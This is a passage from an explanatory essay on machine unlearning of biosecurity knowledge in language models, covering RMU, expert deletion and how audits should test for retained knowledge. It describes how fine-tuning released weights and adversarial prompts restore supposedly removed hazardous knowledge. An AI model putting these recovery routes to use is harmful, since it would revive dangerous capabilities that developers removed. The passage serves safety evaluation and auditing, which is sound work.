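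The 42.8% depends on the order of the steps. Jin and colleagues put the deleted experts back before fine-tuning, so that those experts could absorb any returning knowledge, then deleted them again. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so fine-tuning the reduced model directly is the better guide to what happens after release. When Jin and colleagues did this, the score rose to 63.0%, and to 64.6% on Intern-S2. These scores are lower than for RMU alone, but much of the knowledge still comes back.

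### Where an audit has to look

The REX results also show that searching only one location for knowledge can easily mislead. Deleting the new experts without the RMU step left biosecurity scores of 62.9%, 64.3% and 70.2% in the three models. If we subtract the 25% expected from guessing, the models kept between 65% and 84% of their original scores, even though the training was designed to gather the knowledge in those experts. Jin and colleagues attribute the remainder to the old experts and to weights the training never changed, such as the attention heads.

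Yet when Jin and colleagues returned the new experts to the cleaned Qwen3.5, its score rose from 32.4% to 80.8%, recovering nearly everything it had lost. The two parts behave somewhat like the inputs of an OR gate, since the model scores well with either of them. (The returned experts may also undo some of the cleaning, in which case the rest of the model retains more knowledge than its low score suggests.) An auditor would need to test both removing the experts and adding them back to find this pattern.

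The same caution applies to an audit that concentrates on middle MLPs because causal tracing implicates them. Tracing did not predict where an edit would work, and it cannot rule out copies in other layers. If the model has lookup tables for phrases, as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash does, the audit should also check the tables, because a method like RMU would not change them. The direct path is worth a quick check for technical names, but finding none would give almost no information about procedures.

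Low scores on direct questions are the least informative evidence that a model has lost dangerous knowledge, as Intern-S2's recovery after routine fine-tuning shows. A serious audit would let the model write freely, start some of the answers for it, and fine-tune it on part of the subject while testing it on the rest, all under controlled conditions. Any capable model can learn biology from enough text, so the natural comparison is with a model that never saw the material. If the unlearned model learns the subject much faster, it had kept some of the knowledge. Researchers can make this comparison with the models that O'Brien and colleagues released, since the filtered and unfiltered ones differ only in their data. For a large commercial model, training a filtered counterpart would usually cost too much.

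### When suppression may be enough

Li and colleagues designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private. Users of these models send prompts and receive text, and some can pay to have the model fine-tuned. The company can apply unlearning after that fine-tuning and before deployment, so users never train the unlearned version. It can also watch for suspicious requests and offer the full model to approved researchers. Under these conditions, it matters little whether the weights still contain the knowledge, as long as no prompt brings it out.

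Whether a method meets that condition has to be tested. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would break RMU on Yi-34B. It failed after 2,500 steps, whereas fewer than 50 had been enough for the original model. But they tried only one question from each of two subjects. A few added words brought back the invented authors' names, which suggests that some unlearning methods would fail even against users who can only type prompts. If someone steals the weights, the company can no longer control fine-tuning.

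Suppression is poorly suited to models with public weights. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU does not reduce the risk from these models, because anyone can fine-tune them. Many users will do so for ordinary reasons and may restore the knowledge without noticing. The developer cannot recall the copies, so any resistance to relearning must be in the weights at release. Methods that act during pretraining currently make relearning hardest, but a determined group with enough suitable text could still do it.
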